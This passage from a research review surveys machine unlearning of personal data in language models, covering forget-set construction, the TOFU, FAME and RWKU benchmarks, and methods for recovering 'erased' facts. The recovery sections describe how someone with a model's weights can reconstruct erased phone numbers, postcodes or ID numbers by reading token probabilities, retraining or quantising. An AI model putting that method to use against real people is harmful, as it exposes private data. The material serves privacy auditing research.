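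The software produced 300 questions about the 20 authors. Under a strict matching rule, they covered 37.8% of the 400 facts in the model's training data. The rule undercounts because an original answer often combined several facts that the software had split up. Simply asking the model for questions and answers about each author covered 17.7%. Gradient ascent lowered the average probability of the original answers from 0.990 to 0.372 with the generated set and to 0.303 with the true set. On a single chip, building a set took about four minutes per author, and an unlearning run took about ten minutes.

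Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, map the model's associations with a person instead. Their software prompts the model ten times for short statements about the person and records every name, place, date or title in the answers. In tests on famous people, it kept items that appeared in at least two of the ten answers. It then prompts the model for how each item relates to the person, which produces further items. Finally, it uses the strongest links to write questions whose answer is always the person's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" for Taylor Swift. The training program uses a second set of questions, about associated people such as Ed Sheeran, as examples of what the model should keep.

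With gradient ascent, this set lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score on eight famous people from 67.8 to 53.7, while a set based on Wikipedia lowered it only to 59.6. Negative preference optimisation lowered it to 33.0, but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge quiz from 40.6 to 16.6. Mapping took about 88 rounds of questions for a famous person and 14 for a TOFU author, with up to ten queries per round. For one author, the map included the birthplace, a prize and several books but missed the parents' jobs.

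The forget set is also likely to be missing details that the model rarely outputs. If Talvik's number came up in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing it at least twice in ten answers would be about 0.4%. The number would then be left out, although a user who asked many times could still extract it.

Li and colleagues also varied the share of true statements in their sets from 0% to 100% and found that it made little difference. They and Kim and colleagues probably tested different things, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues' false statements came from the model itself, so they matched associations it already had, and the answer was a name it knew well. Kim and colleagues' unknown facts were correct in the benchmark but new to the model. Unlearning appears to depend on whether the model holds an association, regardless of whether it is true.

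### The dossier problem

A forget set is a list of personal facts, so the company has to collect information about Talvik to erase it. If she writes the list, she gives the company details that its model may never have learned, and Li and colleagues warn that someone could intercept or mishandle them. A company also has trouble checking lists from strangers, which could contain another person's data or examples designed to damage the model. Li and colleagues therefore want users to send only a name and, where needed, a short description, which is easier to check.

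When the model writes the list, Talvik reveals less, but the company ends up with a file on her that did not exist before. A list sorted by person is more revealing than associations scattered across billions of weights, even though, as Kim and colleagues point out, their method brings up only what the model has already memorised. The judges in the Google Spain case objected to search results for much the same reason. Kim and colleagues' software also sends the facts to GPT-4o, so another company would receive them. The company could avoid this by running either of two small open models itself, which did the job nearly as well.

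Yamashita and colleagues' method trains on only the person's name, so it needs no such file. But to check whether it had worked, the company would still need a list of facts to ask the model about.

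## Benchmarks that test forgetting a whole person

A benchmark supplies such a list of facts, together with the people to erase and a way to score the result. Researchers have built two main kinds for entity-level unlearning, the removal of all information about one person from a model. In one kind, they train a model on facts about invented people, then train a second model without some of those people for comparison. In the other, they pick celebrities, such as Stephen King, who already appear in models' ordinary training data. The second kind is more realistic, but it has no comparison model because retraining a large model without one celebrity's data is too expensive.

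### Invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictional authors. They fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, because a looser prompt had produced mostly authors born in the 1970s whose books had "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. They then trained Llama-2-7B for five passes on 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 per author. This raised the model's ROUGE score from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE here measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces in the same order.

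An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%) and keep the rest. For comparison, Maini and colleagues train the same starting model on only the authors to be kept. This takes little computing power and produces the retrained model that the definition of exact unlearning requires. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

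Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on any facts about the authors. A correct answer repeats words from the question, such as the author's name, so even a wrong answer shares words with it. A model that scores near zero after unlearning therefore behaves differently from one that was never trained on the author.

### Comparison with a model that never knew

TOFU's main measure is the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 paraphrases the correct answer and writes five false answers in the same form. If the paraphrase gives an author's genre as historical fiction, a false answer might give it as romance. The ratio is

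R = average of P(false answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrase)^(1/length)

where P is the model's probability for the answer and length is its number of tokens. The exponent stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The paraphrase is there because training inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw. If the paraphrase gets 0.4 after this adjustment and the false answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the truth.

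Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every question about the erased authors, in both the unlearned model and the comparison model. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5, but only 40% of the comparison model's are. The gap at that point is 30 percentage points. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models' ratios had the same distribution. TOFU uses this p-value as its score for "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means the test has detected a difference between the models.

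A second score, model utility, combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors, and world facts. It uses the harmonic mean, so one very bad result pulls the whole score down.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when erasing two authors, even after ten passes through the forget set. Some methods reached it when erasing more authors, but the resulting models were unusable. In one typical run, performance fell most on the retained authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

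TOFU scores improved within months. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for two erased authors. Its method uses the difference between two models' token scores, so the original model's weights can stay unchanged. TOFU measures only a system's outputs, so it cannot penalise leaving those weights unchanged.

The small forget set also makes the test lenient. Two authors provide 40 questions, and with 40 ratios from each model, the largest gap must exceed about 30 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors, a gap of about 10 points is enough. For a single person with 20 questions, as Talvik would have, the gap would need to be about 45 points. For example, Li and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.0013 for two authors before any unlearning, whereas Maini and colleagues' corresponding figure for 20 authors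 was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the unlearned model passed with a forget quality of 0.054, although it still gave the correct answers a length-adjusted probability of 0.44. The same method had reduced that probability to 0.04 with TOFU's own forget set.

### Scores without a comparison

Some newer studies use TOFU's questions but leave out the statistical test. Han et al. and Kim et al. report probabilities and ROUGE scores for the erased authors and treat lower values as better. This gives up the main advantage of inventing people, because the comparison model shows how low a score should be.

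A low score can be misleading. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse questions about 20 authors, and its ROUGE score for those authors fell from 0.98 to 0.02. But the score also fell to 0.02 for the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so the model had apparently learned to refuse almost everything. It still gave the correct answers about the erased authors a length-adjusted probability of 0.67. Maini and colleagues had warned of an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model stops giving an answer but its probability for that answer hardly changes.

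### Whole people and single facts

TOFU is only in English and tests only the removal of a whole person. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *FAME*, point out that people may want their contact details removed but their professional achievements kept. Talvik, for example, might not mind a model revealing that she keeps the books at a furniture maker, as long as it didn't reveal her phone number.

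FAME contains 1,000 invented actors and directors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Every person has 20 facts, including a home address, a phone number and an e-mail address. One version of the test puts each person entirely in the forget set or the retain set, while the other can divide one person's facts between both sets.

Savelli and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on these people and scored the answers with BLEU, which measures overlap in short sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. In the larger model, refusal training came closest to the target for whole people, lowering the score for erased people from 49.2 to 32.4. A model that had never seen them scored 29.2. Scores for retained people did not fall.

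This average doesn't prove near-complete success, because a model that refused a third of the questions and answered the rest as well as before would also score about 32. The study's membership inference test, which is meant to detect whether a given text was in the training data, also suggests that the unlearning was incomplete. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The comparison model scored 0.507, while the unlearned model scored 0.868, only slightly below the 0.903 before unlearning. Savelli and colleagues add that refusing only when asked about erased people is itself a sign that the model has seen them.

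In the smaller model, single facts were much harder to remove than whole people. A method that penalises drift on the retain set closed 82% of the gap to the comparison model for whole people, but only 31% for single facts. In the larger model, the same method closed about 40% of the gap for both. The difficulty may therefore depend on the model, but two small models are too few to establish a pattern.

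Another problem is that a wrong answer can be partly correct. When asked for the birth date of one erased person, born on 21 March 1987, the model gave 18 January 1987. The comparison model guessed a date in 1984. Savelli and colleagues describe wrong answers from this method as successful unlearning in some cases, but this answer still has the correct year.

### Famous people

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RWKU* that a realistic test should begin with knowledge a model acquired in ordinary training. They took a public ranking of famous people and selected the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. The unlearning method receives only the model and the person's name, usually with a short description, so nobody has to hand over personal data again or find every training document behind a fact.

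Most methods need some text to train on, so Jin and colleagues had the model write about the person first. With gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, training on this text produced about as much forgetting as training on the person's Wikipedia page. But the score on related knowledge fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's own text and to 68.1 with the Wikipedia page.

The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the 200 people. Some are fill-in-the-blank sentences and some are direct questions, but more than half are designed to get around the unlearning in one of nine ways. For example, they may be written in French, German or Spanish, offer several answers to choose from, use an alias, or describe the person and ask for the name. Another 11,379 questions test related knowledge that the model should keep. A model that has unlearned Stephen King should be unable to answer who wrote *The Shining* but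 still able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

Among the methods that changed Llama 3 8B's weights, negative preference optimisation removed the most knowledge of the erased person. It lowered the overall score on that person from 79.6 to 26.2, but it also lowered the score on related knowledge from 90.7 to 72.6 and a general knowledge score from 53.5 to 41.2. These results come from erasing one person at a time. When Jin and colleagues tried to erase several people together, gradient ascent began to ruin the model at 30 people, and negative preference optimisation could not erase them without damaging what the model should keep.

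Instructing the model in the prompt to behave as if it had forgotten the person produced an even lower score, 12.8. This changes no weights, so a method that only suppresses knowledge can get the best score on RWKU. The instruction was much less effective with Microsoft's smaller Phi-3 model, where the score fell only from 51.8 to 36.0. RWKU also includes membership inference tests, and most of the methods trained on the model's own text did poorly on them.

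RWKU has no comparison model, so it is hard to say what score would show that the person has been erased. After Llama 3 8B was edited with Han and colleagues' method, it still scored 30.0 on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing alone would produce about 25 if each question had four options. On questions in other languages, the score fell from 45.6 to 23.0, and guessing is less likely to explain the remaining score.

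The test is also limited because Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. It therefore probably misses facts that the model outputs only rarely, as do forget sets that a model writes itself.

### Recent scores

The table shows some of the strongest recent results on the three benchmarks. All scores range from 0 to 100, but TOFU and RWKU measure erasure with ROUGE, while FAME uses BLEU, so scores are comparable only within a benchmark. The comparison column gives the score of a model that never saw the erased people or facts.

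| Test and model | Method | Erased knowledge, before and after | Comparison model | Knowledge to keep, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B-chat | Consistency-aware editing | 97.9 → 27.6 | Not reported | 87.4 → 81.4 |
| FAME, whole people, Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal training | 49.2 → 32.4 | 29.2 | 49.8 → 50.4 |
| FAME, single facts, Llama 3.2 3B | Gradient difference | 47.6 → 39.2 | 29.6 | 47.3 → 48.4 |
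| RWKU, 100 people, Llama 3 8B | Consistency-aware editing | 79.6 → 15.9 | None | 90.7 → 72.2 |
| RWKU, 10 people, Llama 3 8B | Negative preference optimisation with adversarial training | 76.9 → 19.5 | None | 87.6 → 69.5 |

The TOFU and RWKU results come from Han and colleagues. In both RWKU rows, the model lost about a fifth of its score on related knowledge.

The best method depends on how much weight that loss gets. On the same ten people as in the last row, consistency-aware editing removed more information about the erased person, with a final score of 12.9, but the score on related knowledge fell to 53.5. If forgetting and retention count equally, the adversarially trained method did better on those ten people, in both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

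### Forgetting a list instead of a person

A forget set is rarely complete, so a method has to generalise from the listed facts to the rest. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 analysis of entity-level unlearning by Ma and colleagues showed that many methods still behave as if the task were to forget only the listed examples, and that the results depend heavily on the quality of the forget set.

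Ma and colleagues proposed building the forget set by having the model write questions and answers about the person and keeping the pairs it confirms. Li and colleagues tested this on eight famous people with Llama-2-7B-chat and found almost no forgetting. The score on the erased people was 67.8 before unlearning, 67.5 after gradient ascent and 68.4 after negative preference optimisation. Both methods had removed far more with Li and colleagues' own forget sets. Forgetting weakened when those sets covered less of the model's knowledge about a person.

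Kim and colleagues found that unlearning the listed facts about an author weakens the unlisted ones no more than it weakens facts about other authors. They confirmed this with three larger forget sets by calculating how much a step of gradient ascent raises the model's error on the listed and unlisted facts, then subtracting the rise for unrelated authors. The scores are scaled so that 1 is the direct effect on the listed facts before this subtraction. The listed facts scored between 0.57 and 0.97, and the unlisted facts between −0.01 and 0.03.

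TOFU's design may partly explain why forgetting does not spread. The model learns about each invented author from 20 separate question-and-answer pairs, and it may never link these facts as strongly as it links facts about a celebrity. Geva and colleagues found that as a model processes a famous person's name, it adds many of that person's attributes to its internal representation of the name. Forgetting could spread further through knowledge organised in that way.

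RWKU offers some support for this. Gradient ascent on text the model had generated lowered the score on the erased person by 37.7 points and the score on related knowledge by only 11.7. The questions came from Wikipedia, so some were probably about facts that the training text did not mention. But Jin and colleagues do not report separate scores for mentioned and unmentioned facts, which would settle the matter.

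### How close the tests come to a private person

Maini and colleagues think celebrities are the wrong people to test. They doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president, and they expect most erasure requests to concern documents that are rare in the training data. They designed their invented authors to stand in for a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Jin and colleagues object to using invented people because researchers must first teach the model about them.

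Both objections have some merit. The fictitious authors in TOFU are obscure, as Talvik is, but the model is trained on 20 tidy answers about each of them, five times over, at the end of its training. Talvik appears on three pages among trillions of tokens, in whatever form the choir or the newspaper used. Knowledge added at the end may also fade more easily. In FAME, Savelli and colleagues gave the larger model some extra training on the retained people only. The score for the people to be erased fell from 49.2 to 43.3, nearly a third of the way to the comparison model's score. In the smaller model, the score did not fall.

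Invented people also have no connections to one another. FAME is designed so that no two people share a fact, whereas the newspaper story about Talvik is also about Orav. Savelli and colleagues cite two critiques on this point. BLUR, a paper introducing a benchmark of the same name, argues that earlier tests gave overly optimistic results because they assumed a clean separation between what to forget and what to keep. Thaker and colleagues call existing benchmarks weak measures of progress, since small changes that make the data to forget and the data to keep depend on each other can disrupt the results.

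Maini and colleagues had already accepted that finding the right forget and retain sets is a major problem in practice. They say they supply both because methods failed even with that help. On this view, a method that fails TOFU is unlikely to work for Talvik, and passing shows only that a method can do the easier part of the task. Savelli and colleagues also accept that synthetic biographies may not capture the complexity of real requests.

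RWKU's people do have connections, but they are among the best-documented people in the world. Jin and colleagues confirmed that several models had memorised text about them better than text from little-read Wikipedia pages, and even the subjects of those pages are better documented than Talvik. This could bias the results in either direction. A celebrity's facts appear in so many texts that some are likely to survive an attempt at removal, but a well-known name also gives editing methods a clear internal pattern to target, which Talvik's may not. Success or failure with Taylor Swift is therefore weak evidence about Talvik.

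FAME's addresses and phone numbers come closest to what a private person might want removed, but its main results average over all 20 kinds of fact, and BLEU is a poor measure for a number. If the correct answer is a sentence ending in a phone number, a model that gets the number wrong can still score well by reproducing the rest of the sentence. A better test would compare the model's probability for the true number with its probability for random numbers in the same format, as in an audit.

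Another limitation is that FAME covers each person in only one language, so it cannot show whether erasing someone in French also works in German. Savelli and colleagues cite research in which unlearning in one language did not reliably carry over to others, and information remained accessible in less common languages. Neither FAME nor RWKU includes Estonian, the language of the pages about Talvik.

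A closer test would be to write three web pages about an invented bookkeeper, include them in the text for a model's main training, and train a second model without them. The first model would get a realistic amount of exposure to the person, and the second would provide an exact comparison. This requires two full training runs, which rules out the largest models, but Ghosal and colleagues have trained models with up to 1.7 billion weights on web text with planted stories.

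## Tests of whether erased facts come back

A good benchmark score shows that a model no longer answers the benchmark's questions well. Researchers try to recover the erased facts to find out whether they are still in the weights. Success suggests that the unlearning method only suppressed the facts. Failure is weaker evidence that they are gone, because a better attempt might still succeed and an outsider cannot prove removal by examining the weights alone.

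A filter or an instruction in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so nobody needs a test to show that the facts remain. For methods that do change the weights, researchers use five main tests:

| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased or translated questions | A chat window | Users can still obtain the fact, unless the model guessed it |
| Reading output probabilities | Probabilities for every token, even very unlikely ones | The weights still single out the true value |
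| Reading internal states | The weights | The model still computes something related to the fact, which users may or may not be able to obtain |
| Brief retraining | The weights, or a service that retrains the model | The fact survived, if a model that never knew it gains less from the same training |
| Quantisation | The weights | The fact survived, since rounding adds no information about anyone |

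Talvik could run only the first test herself. The company could run all five, and if it publishes the model's weights, so could anyone who downloads them.

### Rephrased and translated questions

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained a model called "Who's Harry Potter" to forget the Harry Potter books. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested it with trivia questions instead of the original measure of forgetting, and found a smaller gap between its scores and those of the model it was made from.

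*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, counting a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of a question. Its test set has 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Other models wrote 15 paraphrases of each question. The researchers asked every paraphrase once on its own and once after three answered questions on other topics, which encourages a model to answer. Compared with asking each question once, this raised the share answered correctly by 31 percentage points for the original Llama 3.2 3B and by 43 points for one unlearned version.

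They also replaced ROUGE, which TOFU and RWKU use to measure shared wording, with a model that judges whether an answer is correct. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", ROUGE scores the false answer "The capital of France is Marseille" at 0.83 and the true answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" at 0.17. In a check of 360 judgments, the judge model agreed closely with six human evaluators.

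The strict rule works well for a phone number, which a model has almost no chance of guessing in 15 attempts, but less well for a home town. If a model that never saw Talvik's data has a one in eight chance of guessing Viljandi each time, and its guesses are independent, the probability that it is right at least once in 15 attempts is 1 − (7/8)¹⁵, or about 87%. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing answers that are hard to guess.

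Many unlearning methods fail on new wordings of a fact because they train on particular ones. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models' prediction error on the erased facts with the error expected of a model that had never learned them. Some unlearned models matched a retrained model on the wordings used in unlearning. On other wordings, their error was on average 2.82 below the never-learned level, which means they gave the erased facts about 17 times the probability. The study rejected 77% to 87% of the models produced by gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and a related method because they still held the facts. Methods that edit the weights more directly made the forgetting extend to new wordings, but they also damaged knowledge that the model should have kept.

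There is less evidence on translation. RWKU's harder questions include translated ones, but Singh and colleagues recovered more facts from unlearned models by asking many English paraphrases than RWKU's questions did. For Talvik, a tester should combine the two approaches by asking many versions of each question in Estonian, the language of the pages about her.

### Reading the output probabilities

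A chatbot's answer shows only the tokens selected for it, but the probabilities of the other tokens can reveal much more. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* demonstrated this in August 2026 with details similar to Talvik's phone number.

The researchers combined 20 first names with 20 surnames to make 400 invented people. Each person has a year of birth between 1975 and 2005, a blood type, a six-character Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Four differently worded questions about each detail give 6,400 question-answer pairs. They trained two open Chinese models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until both models reproduced every answer exactly. They then erased one kind of detail at a time, for 20 people when erasing birth years or blood types and for five when erasing postcodes or insurance numbers.

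The auditor in this study has the unlearned model, the question and the start of the answer, up to the point where the private detail should come. The auditor also knows the detail's format. A postcode alternates between letters and digits, so at each position the auditor considers only the tokens for the 26 letters or the ten digits.

After refusal training, the auditor picks the most probable valid character at each step. The error scores below run from 0, for a correct answer, to 1. For a birth year, the score is the error in years divided by 20, capped at 1. For a postcode, it is the share of wrong characters. For an insurance number, it is the number of single-digit edits needed to correct the answer, divided by nine.

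| Erased detail | DeepSeek-7B: ordinary answer → valid characters only | Qwen3-8B: ordinary answer → valid characters only |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 → 0.10 | 0.85 → 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.30 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.27 |

An error of 0.03 for year of birth means the recovered years were off by about seven months on average. Refusal training had made "I don't know" the most likely answer, but the true value was still the second most likely.

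Gradient ascent leaves the opposite trace, making the correct digit unusually improbable. Suppose the third digit of Talvik's number is 5. A model that never saw the number gives each digit a probability of roughly one in ten. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of 5 in particular, perhaps to one in a billion, while the other nine digits stay above one in a million. The auditor therefore picks the least probable digit, adds it to the prompt and repeats the procedure for the next position.

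The researchers tested models unlearned with gradient ascent plus a penalty for drift on the retain set. When asked for a postcode, one model output a meaningless run of digits, and the error on the erased postcodes was 1.00. Picking the least probable character at each step recovered nearly 97% of the erased information. The study describes this as 97% of the postcodes, but it measured characters, so the share of complete postcodes may be lower. The test covered only five people, with four questions about each.

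As a control, the researchers trained a model on everything except the erased details. Picking the least probable characters barely changed this model's error, which stayed near chance, so the format alone does not reveal the answers. In another test, the longer gradient difference ran, the worse the model's ordinary answers became and the better the auditor could reconstruct the erased details.

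Negative preference optimisation resisted recovery better, probably because its updates shrink as the model forgets. Picking the most probable valid characters recovered little. The researchers then listed the N most probable postcodes and measured how close the closest one was to the true postcode. For lists of ten or more, it was closer than the closest of N random postcodes. Some information therefore remained, although an auditor who didn't know the true postcode would not know which entry to choose.

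With a high learning rate, the auditor could read nothing from some models, but several of those models had also lost much or nearly all of their accuracy on the other invented people.

A stranger would need the probabilities of very unlikely digits to use this method on Talvik's number. A chat window does not show these, but someone with the weights could compute them. That person might not know how the company had erased the number, but could use both ends of the ranking to get two candidate numbers and ring both.

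### Why identifiers behave differently

Other facts support Talvik's employer and home town, but nothing else about her predicts her phone number, and neither does Orav's number.

This isolation makes a number easy to unlearn, since there is only one token to make less likely at each position, and makes the resulting trace easy to read, since there are only ten digits to compare. An auditor who searched the whole vocabulary for the least probable token would usually find a meaningless fragment. Biographical facts have no fixed set of characters, but an auditor can supply a list of candidates, as the study did by comparing all eight blood types. A similar test for Talvik could compare Estonian towns and check whether Viljandi was unusually likely or unlikely.

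Earlier research had found that quantisation, which stores a model at lower precision, could bring back general knowledge in an unlearned model, but it did little to recover private details. The table gives error scores for social insurance numbers. A random guess would usually score between 0.8 and 0.9.

| Unlearning method | 4-bit weights, ordinary answer | Full precision, least probable digits | 4-bit weights, least probable digits |
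|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits did not make the numbers reappear in ordinary answers, and it made the trace that the auditor reads less clear. A regulator should therefore examine the full-precision model, even if the public uses a 4-bit copy. The study does not establish why rounding recovered so little. The unlearning may have changed the weights too much for rounding to undo, since some runs went through the forget set more than 100 times.

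### Reading internal states

Patil, Hase and Bansal reported in 2023 that answers deleted by editing a model could still be extracted from its hidden states, the values that pass between its layers. A common way to look for such traces is with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a fact from those values. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing models that handle images and text, describes how to do this fairly. The tester fits the probe on data about some people and tests it on others, so that it cannot succeed by memorising the answers. The tester also fits one probe to randomly shuffled answers and another to a model that never saw the erased data.

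For a fact like Talvik's home town, it is essential to compare the model with one retrained without her pages. A probe fitted to other Estonians might predict Viljandi from her surname alone, in which case it would make the same prediction from the retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that traces can still be recovered from a model's internal states when its outputs suggest complete forgetting. It argues that evaluators should check whether those states resemble a retrained model's, and whether any remaining difference is random or has a pattern.

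A positive probe result is weaker evidence of a privacy risk than a recovered phone number, because it shows only that related information is present in the model. A user may have no way to turn that information into an answer.

### Brief retraining

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model on some data, then ask it about erased facts that were not in that data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) required that the tested facts be absent from the relearning data, because a model can repeat an answer it was just trained on whether or not it had learned that answer before.

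Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the erased facts and tested them on the others. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts that the models had learned in their main training, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method. The facts could still be recovered when the methods were allowed to do great damage to other knowledge, so the need to protect that knowledge does not explain the recovery. However, even a model that never knew the facts would have a recovery rate above zero, because it would guess some answers correctly. If the questions have four options and the original model scores 75%, guessing will score about 25%, which is a recovery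 rate of 33%.

The retraining data need not be closely related to the erased facts. *BLUR* (2025) found that all the harmless texts it tried could partly reverse unlearning, and that the effect was greater for texts that overlapped more with the erased material. A business that retrained the company's model on pages about choirs in southern Estonia might therefore accidentally restore some of what the company had suppressed about Talvik.

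*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that retraining creates a new model, so recovering a fact this way does not show that the unlearned model would ever reveal it. The study instead tries to recover facts from the unchanged model by emphasizing keywords in the prompt. The objection is strong if the company keeps its weights private and outsiders cannot retrain the model, but much weaker if the weights are public. Even for a private model, testers can check whether the recovered fact came from the retraining data.

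### A fair control

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that many recovery tests put information into the model and then count it as information that survived erasure. The remedy is to give the same retraining to a model that was never trained on the erased facts and compare the results.

Suppose an unlearned model answers 10 of 100 questions about erased facts correctly, and 40 after retraining. If a model that never knew the facts improves from 10 to 35 with the same retraining, the retraining accounts for most of the gain, and only the last five answers suggest that anything survived. Chen and colleagues require the same number of examples and training steps, the same learning rate and the same adjustable weights for both models. They also measure recovery at several amounts of training, because any model will learn the facts eventually.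 *UNO* (2025) made a similar comparison for image generators and found that relearning was easier for the unlearned model than for a retrained model on one dataset and harder on another.

The company has no copy of its model trained without Talvik's three pages, but it could use made-up phone numbers as a partial substitute. It would retrain the model on the other singers' contact details, then check whether Talvik's true number had become more probable than made-up numbers in the same format. Learning the format should raise the probability of all these numbers equally, so a higher probability for the true one would suggest that the model still remembered it.

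Testers also need to check that a model with a low recovery score still works, because a broken model cannot recover anything. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, gradient ascent had the highest robustness score, 0.881 out of 1. But it scored 0.066 on knowledge and abilities that the model should have kept, compared with 0.444 for a model trained without the erased data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Two versions that still worked regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, while those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

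Methods also differ in how much they make a model forget initially. A model left with 40% accuracy has less to regain than one lowered to 10%, so a smaller rise after retraining does not show that its method is better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compared versions with nearly the same accuracy before retraining. Its addition to existing methods, which works on the minor components of a model's internal representations, still reduced how much accuracy came back.

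The measure of forgetting can also mislead a tester. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared measures for text models and found that two that track word-for-word reproduction were particularly reliable. In a similar comparison by Chen and colleagues, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which TOFU uses, was the best at telling models that had seen the erased data from models that had not, but it was less reliable at predicting whether the data would return after relearning.

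### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, so a model needs less memory. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.812 to 0.823, and the low-precision format has steps of 0.1. Both values round to 0.8, and the edit is lost. If this happens to enough of the edited weights, the quantised model will behave much like the model before unlearning. An edit from 0.848 to 0.852 would survive, because the two values round to 0.8 and 0.9, but small edits only occasionally cross a rounding boundary. An 8-bit format covering the same range has steps of about 0.0055, so it would preserve the edit from 0.812 to 0.823.

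Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues first reported in 2024 that quantisation could restore erased knowledge. The finding was worrying because quantising a model to 4 bits is routine and can be done without knowing the erased facts. A regulator might find the facts missing from the full-precision model while the public used a 4-bit copy that contained them.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They made the model unlearn the authors by training a small set of added weights, about 0.3% of the total, and simulated rounding those weights. The table shows accuracy on the erased authors for the methods that had reduced it below 0.05.

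| Method | Full precision | Simulated 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 |
| SCRUB (ascent with a penalty for drift) | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| SalUn (changes only the most influential weights) | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| Gradient difference | 0.008 | 0.151 |

Accuracy on the retained authors hardly changed. Khan and Sohel conclude that 4-bit rounding selectively restores erased content, but their other results make this less certain. When they merged the added weights into the model and quantised it with standard software, accuracy on the erased authors fell, from 0.070 to 0.014 for gradient ascent. 4-bit rounding also did not raise accuracy on questions about historical figures or on news articles. In the 8-bit simulation, every method scored exactly 0.000, even those that had never made the model forget the authors, which suggests a fault in the simulation. Khan and Sohel also give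 no score for a model that never saw the authors, so part of the rise in the table could come from the model guessing fluently again.

Khan and Sohel's remedy adds a second round of gradient ascent to each training step, using a rounded copy of the weights. Rounding has no useful slope, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The program therefore calculates the slope at the rounded weights and applies it to the full-precision ones. This brought accuracy on the erased authors to 0.040 at full precision and 0.044 at 4 bits. But accuracy on the authors the model was supposed to remember was only 0.045, compared with 0.521 after ordinary gradient ascent. A weaker setting raised accuracy on the retained authors to 0.317 but left it at 0.275 on the erased ones. Khan and Sohel call the result an existence proof and not a system ready for use.

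### Evidence that erasure can last

The best evidence against the view that erased facts always come back is from JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues designed. It trains a model to answer "No idea", as refusal training does, but with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the model gives the right refusal token a probability of q, the total push on its token scores is

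2(1 − q) in ordinary refusal training

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) in JensUn

At the start, the refusal is very unlikely. With q = 0.001, the first formula gives about 2 and the second about 0.007. Ordinary refusal training therefore makes large changes before the term that protects other knowledge has any effect. JensUn begins with small changes, so it can train for longer without ruining the model.

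Singh and colleagues applied it to their 100 historical questions in Llama 3.2 3B. Before unlearning, the model answered 76% of them correctly in at least one wording. After 400 steps of unlearning, they retrained the model on either 200 unrelated general knowledge questions or the retain set, which covers related topics such as the Apollo 11 mission. The table shows the percentage of erased questions that the model could answer.

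| Method | Before retraining | After unrelated questions | After related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| Training with the ordinary (KL) loss | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

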